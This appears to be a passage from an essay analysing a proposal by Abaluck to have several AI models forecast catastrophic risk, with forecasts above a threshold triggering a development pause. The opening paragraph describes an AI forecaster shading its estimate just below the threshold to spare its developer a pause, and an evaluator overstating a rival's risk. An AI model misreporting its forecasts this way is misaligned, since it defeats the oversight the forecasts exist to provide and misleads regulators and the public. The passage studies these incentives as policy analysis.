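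Suppose a forecast above 5% triggers a pause, and an honest forecast would be 6%. A forecaster who says 4% instead worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.02², or 0.0004, which is too small to detect in any realistic forecast record. The developer then avoids a pause that might cost it billions. A company whose model serves as an evaluator could also profit from overstating a rival's risk, if that forced the rival to stop.

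Abaluck anticipates much of this. Under this proposal, developers would not run the system, because they have too little incentive to reduce the risk. Several models from different makers would forecast separately, developers would not know which ones, and hiding information would carry heavy penalties. The models would first have to perform well against human forecasters on more frequent events, such as model release dates and benchmark results. But that skill may not carry over to forecasting disasters, and if a forecast led to a pause, no outcome could show whether it had been right. The public would also see only the probabilities, because the models' reasons would be disclosed only to the regulator.

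Abaluck calls a 10% risk of extinction within a year clearly unacceptable but doesn't otherwise specify the threshold. The rule for combining the evaluators' forecasts could matter just as much. If five evaluators gave 2%, 3%, 4%, 6% and 9%, a 5% threshold would stop the developer if the rule used the highest forecast, but not if it used the median or the average. The regulator would have to choose the rule before anyone had seen the forecasts.
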